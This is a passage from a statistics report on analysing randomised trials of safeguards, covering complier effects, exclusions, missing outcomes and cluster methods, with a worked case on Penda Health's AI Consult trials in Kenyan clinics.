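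Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by uptake gives the same answer, −0.8 / 0.4 = −2.0, which is the complier effect. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.4 gives about −3.4 to −0.6. This treats uptake as exactly known, but with so many users an error of a point or two in uptake would barely change the interval. If some comparison users could also get the safeguard, as in a trial that randomises encouragement, the company would instead divide by the difference in use between the groups.

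The step prevents four in five of the losses its users would have suffered, but only one in five of all losses, because the people most at risk left it off. Readers would judge the step quite differently depending on which number they saw, so the company should publish both, along with the uptake.

### Exclusions after assignment

According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, an intention-to-treat analysis must include every person assigned and keep each of them in their assigned group. Many analyses described as intention-to-treat leave out some of the people assigned.

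*Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* lists typical reasons for dropping people: their data are incomplete, they did not receive the treatment, or they turned out to be ineligible. Dropping people who did not receive the treatment brings back the per-protocol problem, though it can look like harmless data cleaning. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users in the safeguard teams never received the offer because they were on leave. People on leave do not use the agent, so none of them lost any data. If the company excludes them, the safeguard group's harm rate rises to 32/950, or 3.4%, and the measured benefit falls from 0.8 points to about 0.6. The comparison group has just as many people on leave, but they stay in the analysis because nobody in that group was due to receive an offer.

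Dropping ineligible people from the analysis can be safe. A company that finds its own testers' accounts in the trial can remove them from both groups if the rule for removal uses only facts from before the assignment and whoever applies it does not know which group each account is in. A rule that removed accounts that had not finished setting up the confirmation step would not qualify, because the setup happens after the assignment. Such exclusions also matter in judging the trial of an AI safety check in Kenyan clinics.

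### Missing outcomes

People can also drop out of the results without anyone excluding them. Suppose 10% of users in each group leave the service before day 90, and the company can no longer check their folders. In the comparison group, those who leave are harmed at the same rate as those who stay, so 36 of the remaining 900 suffer harm, still 4.0%. In the safeguard group, some users who lose data anyway blame the product and cancel, so those who leave include 10 of the 32 people harmed. That leaves 22 recorded losses among the remaining 900 users, or 2.4%. The safeguard now appears to reduce harm by 1.6 percentage points, twice the real reduction, even though the same share of users left each group.

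The best remedy is to collect the outcome anyway. The company can ask departing teams for permission to keep comparing their folders until the follow-up ends, and it should keep following people who stop using the agent but stay on a team. White (2011), in *Strategies for handling missing data in randomised trials*, notes that no analysis can recover the statistical power lost to missing outcomes.

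Filling in missing outcomes requires a guess about the people who left. One old method, "last observation carried forward", repeats each person's latest known value. In this trial, it would count a user who left on day 30 without a loss as safe until day 90. White considers the assumption behind this method rarely justified. A more careful method, multiple imputation, predicts each missing outcome several times from the records of similar people and combines the results, so that the interval reflects the uncertainty of the predictions. The results are still biased if people left because of something the records do not contain, such as a loss that the company never saw.

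Nobody can check the guess directly, so researchers test how much the result depends on it. *Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data* includes two extreme scenarios among its options. The worst case counts every missing person in the safeguard group as harmed and every missing person in the comparison group as unharmed, and the best case does the reverse. For a rare harm, these scenarios are too extreme to help much. If just 1% of outcomes were missing in each group, the estimated effect would range from −1.8 to +0.2 points.

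A more useful check is to calculate what rate of harm among the missing people would overturn the result. Suppose 5% are missing from each group, the recorded rates are 4.0% and 3.2%, and the missing comparison users fared like the rest of their group. The benefit would vanish only if 19% of the missing people in the safeguard group had suffered harm, six times the rate among those the company could follow. But a rate of about 8% would bring the upper end of the confidence interval to zero. The company could then look at why people left and judge whether 8% is plausible.

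### What the complier effect assumes

Dividing by uptake is an application of instrumental variables, a method economists developed to study the effects of things people choose for themselves. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named the result the local average treatment effect. In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993; journal version 1996) tied the method to randomised experiments and explained when the result is an average effect on compliers, the people who use a treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise. Whatever their assignment, always-takers use the treatment and never-takers do not. Defiers use it only if they are not assigned to it.

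*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) illustrates the assumptions with a trial of flu vaccination by McDonald, Hui and Tierney. Randomly chosen doctors received a letter urging them to vaccinate their patients. Of the 2,861 patients, an estimated 19% would have had the vaccine whether or not their doctor received the letter, 69% would not have had it in either case, and 12% would have had it only if their doctor received the letter. A safeguard can violate each of the assumptions in the following ways.

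#### Random assignment

The trial must offer the safeguard to customers at random. If account managers quietly move worried customers into the safeguard group, assignment is no longer random, which biases even the intention-to-treat estimate.

#### No effect except through use

The analysis assumes that the assignment changes harm only by changing who uses the safeguard. This is called the exclusion restriction, and Imbens calls it the most critical of the assumptions and typically the most controversial. In the flu trial, it would fail if doctors who got the letter also told high-risk patients to avoid crowds, because that advice would help people who were going to have the vaccine anyway.

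Suppose the announcement of the confirmation step mentions accidental deletions, and reading about them reduces harm among people who leave the step off from 5.0% to 4.5%. For every 1,000 people in the safeguard group, 27 of the 600 who leave the step off then suffer harm instead of 30. The intention-to-treat effect becomes −1.1 percentage points, which correctly measures the combined effect of the offer and its announcement. But dividing by 0.4 gives −2.75, although using the step still lowers risk by only 2.0 points. The estimate is too large because it includes the benefit to non-users, and the error grows as uptake falls. The announcement could instead increase harm among non-users by giving them the impression that the agent now checks itself, which would make the step look less effective than it is.

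Defining use too strictly breaks the same assumption. If the company counted as users only the 12% who changed or cancelled an action after a message, it would estimate an effect of −0.8/0.12 = −6.7 points. That would be right only if people who read the messages without changing anything got no benefit, not even from being more careful afterwards. Of the stages of uptake the company logs, "ever switched on" is the safest to divide by, because people who never switched the step on cannot have benefited directly from its messages.

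#### No interference

*Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) shows that the ratio equals the complier effect when there is no interference. Assigning whole teams protects the intention-to-treat effect, but people who left the step off can still benefit when a colleague corrects the contact list. This distorts the ratio in the same way as the announcement did. If colleagues' benefits are large, the company should report the ratio as the team's total benefit per user of the step, not as the benefit to that user.

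#### No defiers

In the running example, this assumption, called monotonicity, holds automatically because the comparison teams have no access to the step. It can fail when a company only encourages people to use a step that everyone already has, because some users who would have used it unprompted may switch it off after repeated reminders.

Angrist and colleagues showed that defiers then count with a negative weight. If *c* and *d* are the shares of compliers and defiers, the ratio equals

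(*c* × effect on compliers − *d* × effect on defiers) / (*c* − *d*).

Suppose 35% of people are compliers, whose risk the step lowers by 1 point, and 5% are defiers, who run risky jobs all day and whose risk it lowers by 8 points. The ratio is (−0.35 + 0.40)/0.30, or about +0.2, so a step that helps everyone who uses it would appear to cause harm. Imbens regards defiers as unlikely when the assignment simply makes a treatment more attractive, and a small share of them has little effect on the estimate unless the step affects them very differently from compliers. The company can reduce the chance of defiance by sending only one polite invitation.

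#### Enough people respond

If only 3% of users switched the step on, dividing by 0.03 would raise the standard error from 0.29 points to nearly 10. The company would then learn almost nothing about the effect of using the step.

#### Checking the assumptions

The data can sometimes show that at least one of these assumptions is false. If the offer does nothing to people who ignore it, the harmed non-users in the safeguard group cannot outnumber all the harmed people in an equally large comparison group, apart from chance. Here there are 30 harmed non-users per 1,000 people in the safeguard group and 40 harmed people per 1,000 in the comparison group, so the data pass this check. If there were 45 harmed non-users per 1,000, the company should suspect false reassurance or a difference in how it detected losses. Imbens reports that the flu data slightly fail a similar check, though not by a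 statistically significant amount. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) examines how to test random assignment, monotonicity and the exclusion restriction jointly. Passing proves little, because no test catches every violation. For instance, the announcement example would have passed easily, with 27 harmed non-users per 1,000.

### Whether the complier effect is worth knowing

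Several prominent statisticians and economists doubt that the effect on compliers is useful to know. As *Sharp instruments for classifying compliers and generalizing causal effects* (2018) recounts, Robins and Greenland objected early on that nobody can identify the compliers, and Pearl argued that such a group is no basis for policy. Deaton compared researchers who study compliers to a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there.

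Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, add that the compliers change with the method of encouragement. The people who respond to an email invitation are a different group from those who keep a setting because it is on by default. The complier effect is also poorly suited to treatments that people start and stop, as many will with a confirmation step. They think researchers should return to estimating the effect on the whole population, even if they can only give a range.

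Imbens agrees that the complier effect is a second-best quantity, but defends it as the only average effect of use that such a trial can estimate credibly. He compares it to the result of a medical trial that enrolled only men, which the researcher should report while admitting that it may not hold for women. Swanson and Hernán reply that researchers cannot identify individual compliers the way a doctor can identify male patients.

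This objection is weaker in the running example. Since the comparison teams had no access, everyone in the safeguard group who switched on the step is a complier. The company can therefore list the compliers by name and see what jobs they do and how many backups they kept before the trial. *Sharp instruments* argues that even in designs where nobody can list the compliers, the objections are much weaker if background data predict well who they are, because the complier effect is then close to an effect on a recognisable group.

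The critics have a stronger case when the company considers making the step compulsory. The company then needs to know the effect on the 60% who left the step off. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that the trial cannot show this without further assumptions, because nobody observed these people using the step. The company can still calculate upper and lower limits for the fall in overall harm. If the step would remove all the risk to this 60%, making everyone use it would lower overall harm from 4.0% to 0.2%, a fall of 3.8 points. If it did nothing for them, harm would fall by 0.8 points. So as long as the step does not make these people worse off, making it compulsory would prevent between 8 and 38 cases of harm per 1,000 users. Assuming that everyone would benefit by 2.0 points gives a figure inside that range, but the data give no reason to prefer it to any other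 figure in the range.

Swanson and Hernán do the same for the flu trial. With no limit on the unobserved outcomes, the effect of vaccinating everyone could lie anywhere from 24 fewer flu-related hospital visits per 100 patients to 64 more. If at most 10% of the never-takers would have gone to hospital after vaccination, and at most 10% of the always-takers without it, the range narrows to between 7 fewer and 2 more. Lowering the limit for the never-takers to 5% narrows it further, to between 7 and 2 fewer. If either of the narrower ranges is right, the complier effect of about 12 fewer overstates what vaccinating everyone would have achieved.

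Imbens (2014), in *Rejoinder*, replies that he had proposed reporting both the complier effect and the range for the whole population. Two trials can give the same range even though only one provides good evidence that the treatment works for anybody. He also notes that the people in a trial may differ from those a policy will later cover, so the average over everyone in the trial is not necessarily the right target either. Publishing a good result for an optional safeguard may persuade a different sort of person to switch it on.

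### Analysing teams instead of individuals

The main analysis, like the standard error above, has to account for the similarity between colleagues. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* describes three common ways to do this.

#### Cluster averages

The simplest method calculates the rate of harm among each team's users, then compares the 337 rates in one group with the 337 in the other. With the correlation assumed here, the teams' recorded rates would have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points in the comparison group and 3.5 in the safeguard group. Dividing each by √337 gives standard errors of 0.21 and 0.19, which combine to 0.29, the same figure as before. The analyst can adjust for a team's earlier losses by including them in a regression on these rates.

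A plain average across teams gives a team of five as much weight as a team of 200, so it estimates the effect on the average team. This can differ from the effect on the average user if the step works better in small teams. Weighting each team by its size estimates the effect on the average user.

#### Mixed models

A mixed-effects model analyses individual users but gives each team its own underlying tendency to suffer losses, and assumes that these tendencies follow a bell curve. It can adjust for facts about the user and the team. For a yes-or-no outcome, it usually produces an odds ratio, which is about 0.79 here. The analyst should convert this into a difference in risk so that managers can compare it with the cost of the step.

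#### Generalised estimating equations

This method also analyses individuals, but it models only the average risk in each group and assumes a certain degree of similarity between colleagues. It then calculates the standard error from how much the teams' results actually vary, so with many teams the standard error is reliable even if that assumption is wrong.

With 674 teams, the three methods should nearly agree if they estimate the same quantity. The company should still name one method in advance, just as it defines harm in advance.

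#### Corrections for small numbers of clusters

The choice of analysis matters more when a trial has few clusters, which is common. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which the median number of clusters was as low as 12. Mixed models and generalised estimating equations both rely on having many clusters, and they give p-values that are too small when there are few. According to the protocol, corrections become necessary with fewer than 30 to 40 clusters for mixed models and fewer than 40 to 50 for generalised estimating equations.

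Some corrections enlarge the standard error. Others replace the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about how much clusters vary. With five organisations per group, a comparison of their averages uses a multiplier of 2.31, which makes the interval 18% wider. With three per group, the multiplier is 2.78. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out that the added width reduces power, so the company has to allow for it when planning the size of the trial. The article also describes cluster averages as particularly suitable when there are very few clusters.

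Researchers have not settled on the best way to analyse a rare harm in a small number of clusters. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, ran simulations with 8 to 30 clusters because it was unclear which analysis to prefer. Most research on the corrections has dealt with odds ratios, so there is little evidence, according to the protocol, on which correction to use for differences in risk.

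#### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test avoids most of these assumptions by repeating the assignment on a computer. The analyst keeps every team's harm rate as recorded, shuffles the labels "safeguard" and "comparison" among the teams, and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of 10,000 such shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. In the example, about 5 shuffles in 1,000 would produce a difference of 0.8 points or more.

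The shuffles have to follow the rules of the original assignment. If the company assigned teams within strata, the analyst may swap labels only within each stratum. The null hypothesis is that the offer changed nobody's outcome. To get a confidence interval, the analyst repeats the test for other assumed effects, such as a fall of half a point in every team. The interval consists of all the effects that the test does not reject.

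#### The complier effect in a team trial

When whole teams enter the trial, the calculation is still the difference in average harm divided by the difference in average use. *Estimation Methods for Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018), which analyses a trial of smartcard payments in India, shows that the result is a weighted average over clusters, with more weight on those with more compliers. A team where 45 people switched the step on therefore has far more influence than a team where two did. If the step works best when nearly everyone on a team uses it, the estimate will overstate the benefit for someone who would be the only user on their team.

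### How to read a null result

Suppose the trial had ended with 4.0% harmed in the comparison group and 3.9% in the safeguard group. The difference of −0.1 percentage points is not statistically significant, and a press release might say that the confirmation step does not work. Whether that is a fair summary depends on which effects the confidence interval excludes.

With 337 teams per group, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.5, which excludes a benefit of 0.8 points, the size the company had planned for, or more. With the 46 teams per group that the company would have chosen if it had expected full uptake, the same difference would have an interval of about −1.7 to +1.5. That result should not change anyone's mind about the step, because it is compatible with preventing over 40% of all harm and with increasing harm by more than a third.

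The company can then compare the interval with the smallest benefit that would justify the step. If the step takes 30 minutes of each user's time over the 90 days and a typical loss takes up 40 hours of work, the step must prevent a loss for at least one user in 80 to save as much time as it uses. That is a benefit of 1.25 points. The larger trial's interval excludes a benefit that large, so the company can drop the step with some confidence. If a typical loss takes up 200 hours, a benefit of 0.25 points would be enough. That is well inside the interval, so even a trial with 33,700 users doesn't settle whether to keep the step.

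When uptake is low, a null result is weak evidence about the effect of using the safeguard. At 40% uptake, the larger trial's interval for the complier effect is about −1.7 to +1.2 points, which rules out a 2-point benefit to users. At 5% uptake, the interval would be about −14 to +10 points. The company would know that offering the step in this way achieves little, but it would have learned almost nothing about whether the step protects the people who use it. Improving the set-up and testing again might then be better than abandoning the idea.

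Low uptake can also make a harmful safeguard look safe. If using the step raised a person's risk by 1 percentage point, perhaps because people stopped checking their own work, the intention-to-treat effect at 40% uptake would be only +0.4 points. The larger trial's interval includes that value. A company that wants to claim its safeguard has no side effects should check the upper end of the complier interval, which here is about 12 extra losses per 1,000 users of the step.

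The flu trial shows that a non-significant result can leave a wide range of effects possible. About 7.8% of patients whose doctors got the letter had a flu-related hospital visit, against 9.3% of the others. The difference of −1.5 points has a standard error of 1.1, so the interval runs from about −3.7 to +0.7. The letter may therefore have prevented more than a third of these visits or slightly increased them. For the patients who had the vaccine because of the letter, the estimate is −12.5 points, with an interval of roughly −30 to +5. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the trial assigned the letter by doctor, but Imbens had no record of which patients shared a doctor and had to analyse them as if they were independent.

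## A worked case: an AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is software that reads a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Two consecutive studies tested it in 2025. In the first, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. In the second, treatment failed about as often whether or not the clinician had the tool.

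AI Consult guards against mistakes by people, unlike the other safeguards in this report, which are applied to AI systems. The same trial method works here because an alert from AI Consult has to go through much the same steps as the confirmation message in the running example. Clinicians also influence each other, as colleagues on a team do, and the harm is rare.

### From a button to a background check

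Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus an internship and treats everything from coughs to chest pain. The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

Two safety reviews of that version disagree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own staff checked 100 random cases, 99 of which had enough documentation to judge, and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, 99 random cases would contain no harmful advice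 only about three times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement. More likely, the reviewers applied different standards or the tool changed between the reviews.

The second version, which both 2025 studies tested, runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software checks the notes so far. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but can still leave the decision unchanged.

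### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so assignment was stratified by clinic. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without.

The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups, with 20,589 and 18,990 visits, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits for the first group, which produces the larger total, so someone probably swapped two digits. The lower total fits the rest of the data, since 1,166 of the 40,745 visits by patients who had consented involved clinicians from both groups, which leaves 39,579. The mistake does not affect the error rates, because these come from a sample.

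A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know that the study was about an AI tool or which clinicians had it. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main analysis starts on 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction in main period (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided, main period |
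|---|---:|---:|---:|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

The main-period figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Adjusting for similarity between visits to the same clinician barely changed the relative reductions, which became 16.8% and 12.2%.

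Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.22 to 0.29 out of 1. If rating mistakes are equally common in both groups, they only shrink the measured difference. A more serious weakness is that the raters saw only the clinicians' notes, and a fuller note may make the same care look better. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group.

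The median visit also lasted longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool avoided one treatment error per 13.9 visits, so clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each error avoided.

### Shadow mode, red alerts and coaching

Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the comparison clinicians, logging the alerts they would have received. It could therefore compare both groups on a measure of uptake it called the "left in red" rate. This is the share of visits in which the tool's final check of at least one part of the record was still red. When a clinician fixes a problem, the tool checks again and the result will probably turn yellow or green.

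At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Without shadow mode, Penda might have credited the tool with every red warning that cleared during a visit, although about as many cleared among clinicians who never saw the warnings. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the software was often so slow that its advice arrived late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

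Penda sped up the software, and in March it began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The rate then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

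The left-in-red rate is a reasonable but imperfect guide to quality. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment check stayed red, 54% where it ended yellow and 34% where it ended green. For investigations, the error rate did not clearly differ by colour. The left-in-red rate may also have become less informative once Penda ranked clinicians by it, because a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by adding a sentence to the notes. Treatment errors fell by 19% and 22% based on ratings by two OpenAI models, compared with 13% based on the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

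They also conclude that coaching was a key reason for the tool's success. The fall in the left-in-red rate supports this, but Penda coached every clinician who had the tool, so there was no uncoached group for comparison. The rate may also have fallen because the software got faster and clinicians had more practice. The evidence from the error ratings is weaker still. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference in treatment errors between the two periods, and 0.18 for diagnostic errors. Without Penda's coaching, another clinic network might see a smaller benefit.

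### What the first study found out about patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit but reached only about 38% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

Another patient measure, whether people sought care elsewhere, may be misleading. Patients were less likely to go elsewhere if their clinician had given them inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted. A tool that prevented unnecessary prescriptions could therefore look worse on this measure.

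Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one death in each group. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool logged several red alerts that nobody could see. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts recommended oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable. But the tool raised red alerts in nearly half of all visits, so a visible alert might not have changed the outcome.

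OpenAI funded the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. OpenAI's health AI lead, Karan Singhal, led the study, according to TIME. Penda, which employs many of the other researchers, built the tool. Hiding the group assignments from the raters limits how much these interests could have influenced the ratings, but a more independent test was desirable.

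### The second study: treatment failures

PATH (2025), a global health non-profit, announced such a test in March 2025, while the first study was still running. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial included 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 with the tool and 51 without. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

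The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event. The patients, callers and judges did not know who had the tool. The researchers lost touch with only about 1% of patients, so the outcome is much better evidence about harm than the first study's calls. But it combines very different events, and some inappropriate prescriptions hurt nobody.

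Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks. The adjusted result therefore suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher in that group.

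#### Rebuilding the sample size

The researchers planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1% with 80% power. The usual formula gives

2.80² × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,310 patients per group.

Multiplying by their assumed design effect of 1.5 gives about 3,470 patients per group. Allowing for a 10% loss of patients raises this to about 3,860 per group, or 7,700 in total. They aimed for 9,000, about 90 for each of 100 clinicians, which left some margin. With 90 patients per clinician, a design effect of 1.5 implies an intracluster correlation of about 0.006.

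The assumption that the tool would halve failures was the weak point. In the first study, clinicians who had received coaching made only 13% fewer treatment errors. If failures also fell by 13%, from 2.0% to 1.74%, the same formula would require about 128,000 patients before allowing for losses. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers and PATH's chief AI officer, gave a similar figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

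The trial was too small to give a precise result because Agweyu and colleagues expected too large an effect. They attribute the imprecision partly to a lower event rate than they had anticipated, but the comparison group's failure rate was 2.0%, the rate they had planned for.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The two results can point in opposite directions if the group with the tool saw more of its patients in clinics where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter in both clinics:

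| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-risk | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Low-risk | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Combining the clinics' results makes the tool look harmful because three-quarters of the patients treated with the tool came from the high-risk clinic, compared with only a quarter of those treated without it. Comparing patients within each clinic shows that the tool helped.

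The real trial was uneven enough for this to happen. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. Agweyu and colleagues describe random assignment in blocks, but do not mention dividing the clinicians within each clinic, as Penda did in the first study. The patient numbers cannot prove that uneven clinics caused the reversal. The adjustment also stops a few busy clinicians with many failures from dominating the result, which could have contributed to the reversal.

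Given this imbalance, the adjusted result is more trustworthy than the raw one. But it depends on a statistical model, and the data contain only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. The researchers also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations.

In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues reasonably conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Press coverage has been less careful. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the group with the tool had more failures in the raw count. According to the headline of Pkhakadze (2026), in *Takeaway*, the tool showed no benefit,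 although the interval includes a relative reduction of more than 40%.

The researchers go too far in calling the tool safe in their abstract. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with almost twice the risk with the tool. Later in the article, the researchers acknowledge that the trial cannot establish that care is equally safe with and without it.

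No journal appears to have published a formal critique of either study yet. Among outside researchers, Jonathan Chen of Stanford told NPR that the trial is important because it goes beyond simulated tests. Nicholas Okumu of Kenyatta National Hospital warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continued oversight.

### Patients missing from the analysis

Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis intention-to-treat, but it leaves out 254 patients, 130 with the tool and 124 without. They give conflicting reasons for the exclusions. In the flow diagram, they describe these patients as having seen several clinicians from the same group. Elsewhere, they write that departures from the protocol made it uncertain which group the patients belonged to or whether the tool was in use. In the methods section, they state that patients whose clinician came from the wrong group remained in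 the intention-to-treat analysis.

If the diagram is right, each of the 254 patients clearly belonged to one group, and all of them could have stayed in the analysis. The researchers had already removed another 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups. They had also removed 570 whose clinician had not agreed to take part, which is easier to defend because those clinicians were in neither group.

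Excluding patients who saw more than one clinician is risky because the exclusion depends on what happened after assignment. The researchers list follow-up reviews among the reasons patients saw a second clinician. A patient who returns because a treatment is not working may see someone new, so this rule could remove some of the failures the trial was meant to count. Keeping every patient in the group of the first clinician they saw would have avoided this problem.

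The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. In total, the analysis left out 355 patients who had already been assigned to groups, which is more than the 196 failures counted among the patients who remained. If the 254 had failed at the usual 2%, including them would change almost nothing. But if ten of the 130 and two of the 124 had failed, the raw difference would double, from about 1.5 extra failures per 1,000 patients to 3.1, which would still be well within the range of chance. The exclusions probably do not hide a clear benefit or harm, but the analysis does not meet the strict definition of intention-to-treat.

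A software error also gave some comparison clinicians access to AI Consult. It affected 45 visits, about 1% of the comparison group, before staff corrected it, so it would have diluted any measured benefit by only about 1%. The per-protocol analysis includes 33 fewer comparison patients than the main analysis, probably because of this error, and its odds ratio is the same.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

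Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partially in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' choice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

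These figures measure heeding more directly than the left-in-red rate does, because a person judged whether the clinician had acted on the advice. But in the second trial the researchers switched the tool off for comparison clinicians, and they report no shadow-mode results. Some clinicians who followed an alert might have made the same change without it, as clinicians in the first study's comparison group often did.

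Penda also coached clinicians to respond to alerts during the first study, while the second trial added no incentives or enforcement. Agweyu and colleagues present the second trial as a test of the tool in routine care. That is a fair choice, but it means the trial does not test the combination of tool and coaching that produced the first study's main results.

### Why better notes did not bring fewer failures

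The second trial confirmed that the tool improves notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing who had the tool. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Treatment failures still did not clearly fall, which could have several explanations.

#### Too few failures

The trial could detect a halving of failures but not a reduction of 10% or 20%, so it would probably have missed a benefit in proportion to the first study's results. This explains why the result is inconclusive, but it is not evidence that the benefit exists.

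#### Partial adherence

Suppose the tool would halve failures if clinicians always followed it, and that partially following an alert gives half the benefit. With the adherence seen in the 1,000 cases, clinicians would get about 48% of the full benefit, and failures would fall by about 24%, from 2.0% to about 1.5%. Detecting this reduction would take about 35,000 patients before allowing for losses. The reduction is close to the adjusted estimate, but the match is weak evidence because the starting assumptions are guesses. The researchers do not list partial adherence among the assumptions behind their sample size.

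#### Contamination

Comparison clinicians could have learned from colleagues who had the tool. In the first study, one clinician mentioned a "ripple effect on non users of AI". This effect appears to have been small, because the comparison group's left-in-red rate, recorded in shadow mode, stayed near 40% throughout.

Carry-over from the first study may matter more. The second trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so many of its comparison clinicians may have just spent 11 weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues had reported that clinicians learned from it. If half of the comparison clinicians had used the tool and kept half of the benefit, the measured effect would be a quarter too small. Agweyu and colleagues do not list this among the trial's limitations.

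#### A weak link between notes and health

In the first study, the physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients Penda reached were not feeling better after eight days. Most of these errors evidently did not prevent a quick recovery. Alastair Denniston, one of the second trial's researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. In *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, Sofi had already drawn a similar lesson from the first study. Other errors, such as a missed diagnosis of high blood pressure, do harm too slowly for a 14-day trial to detect.

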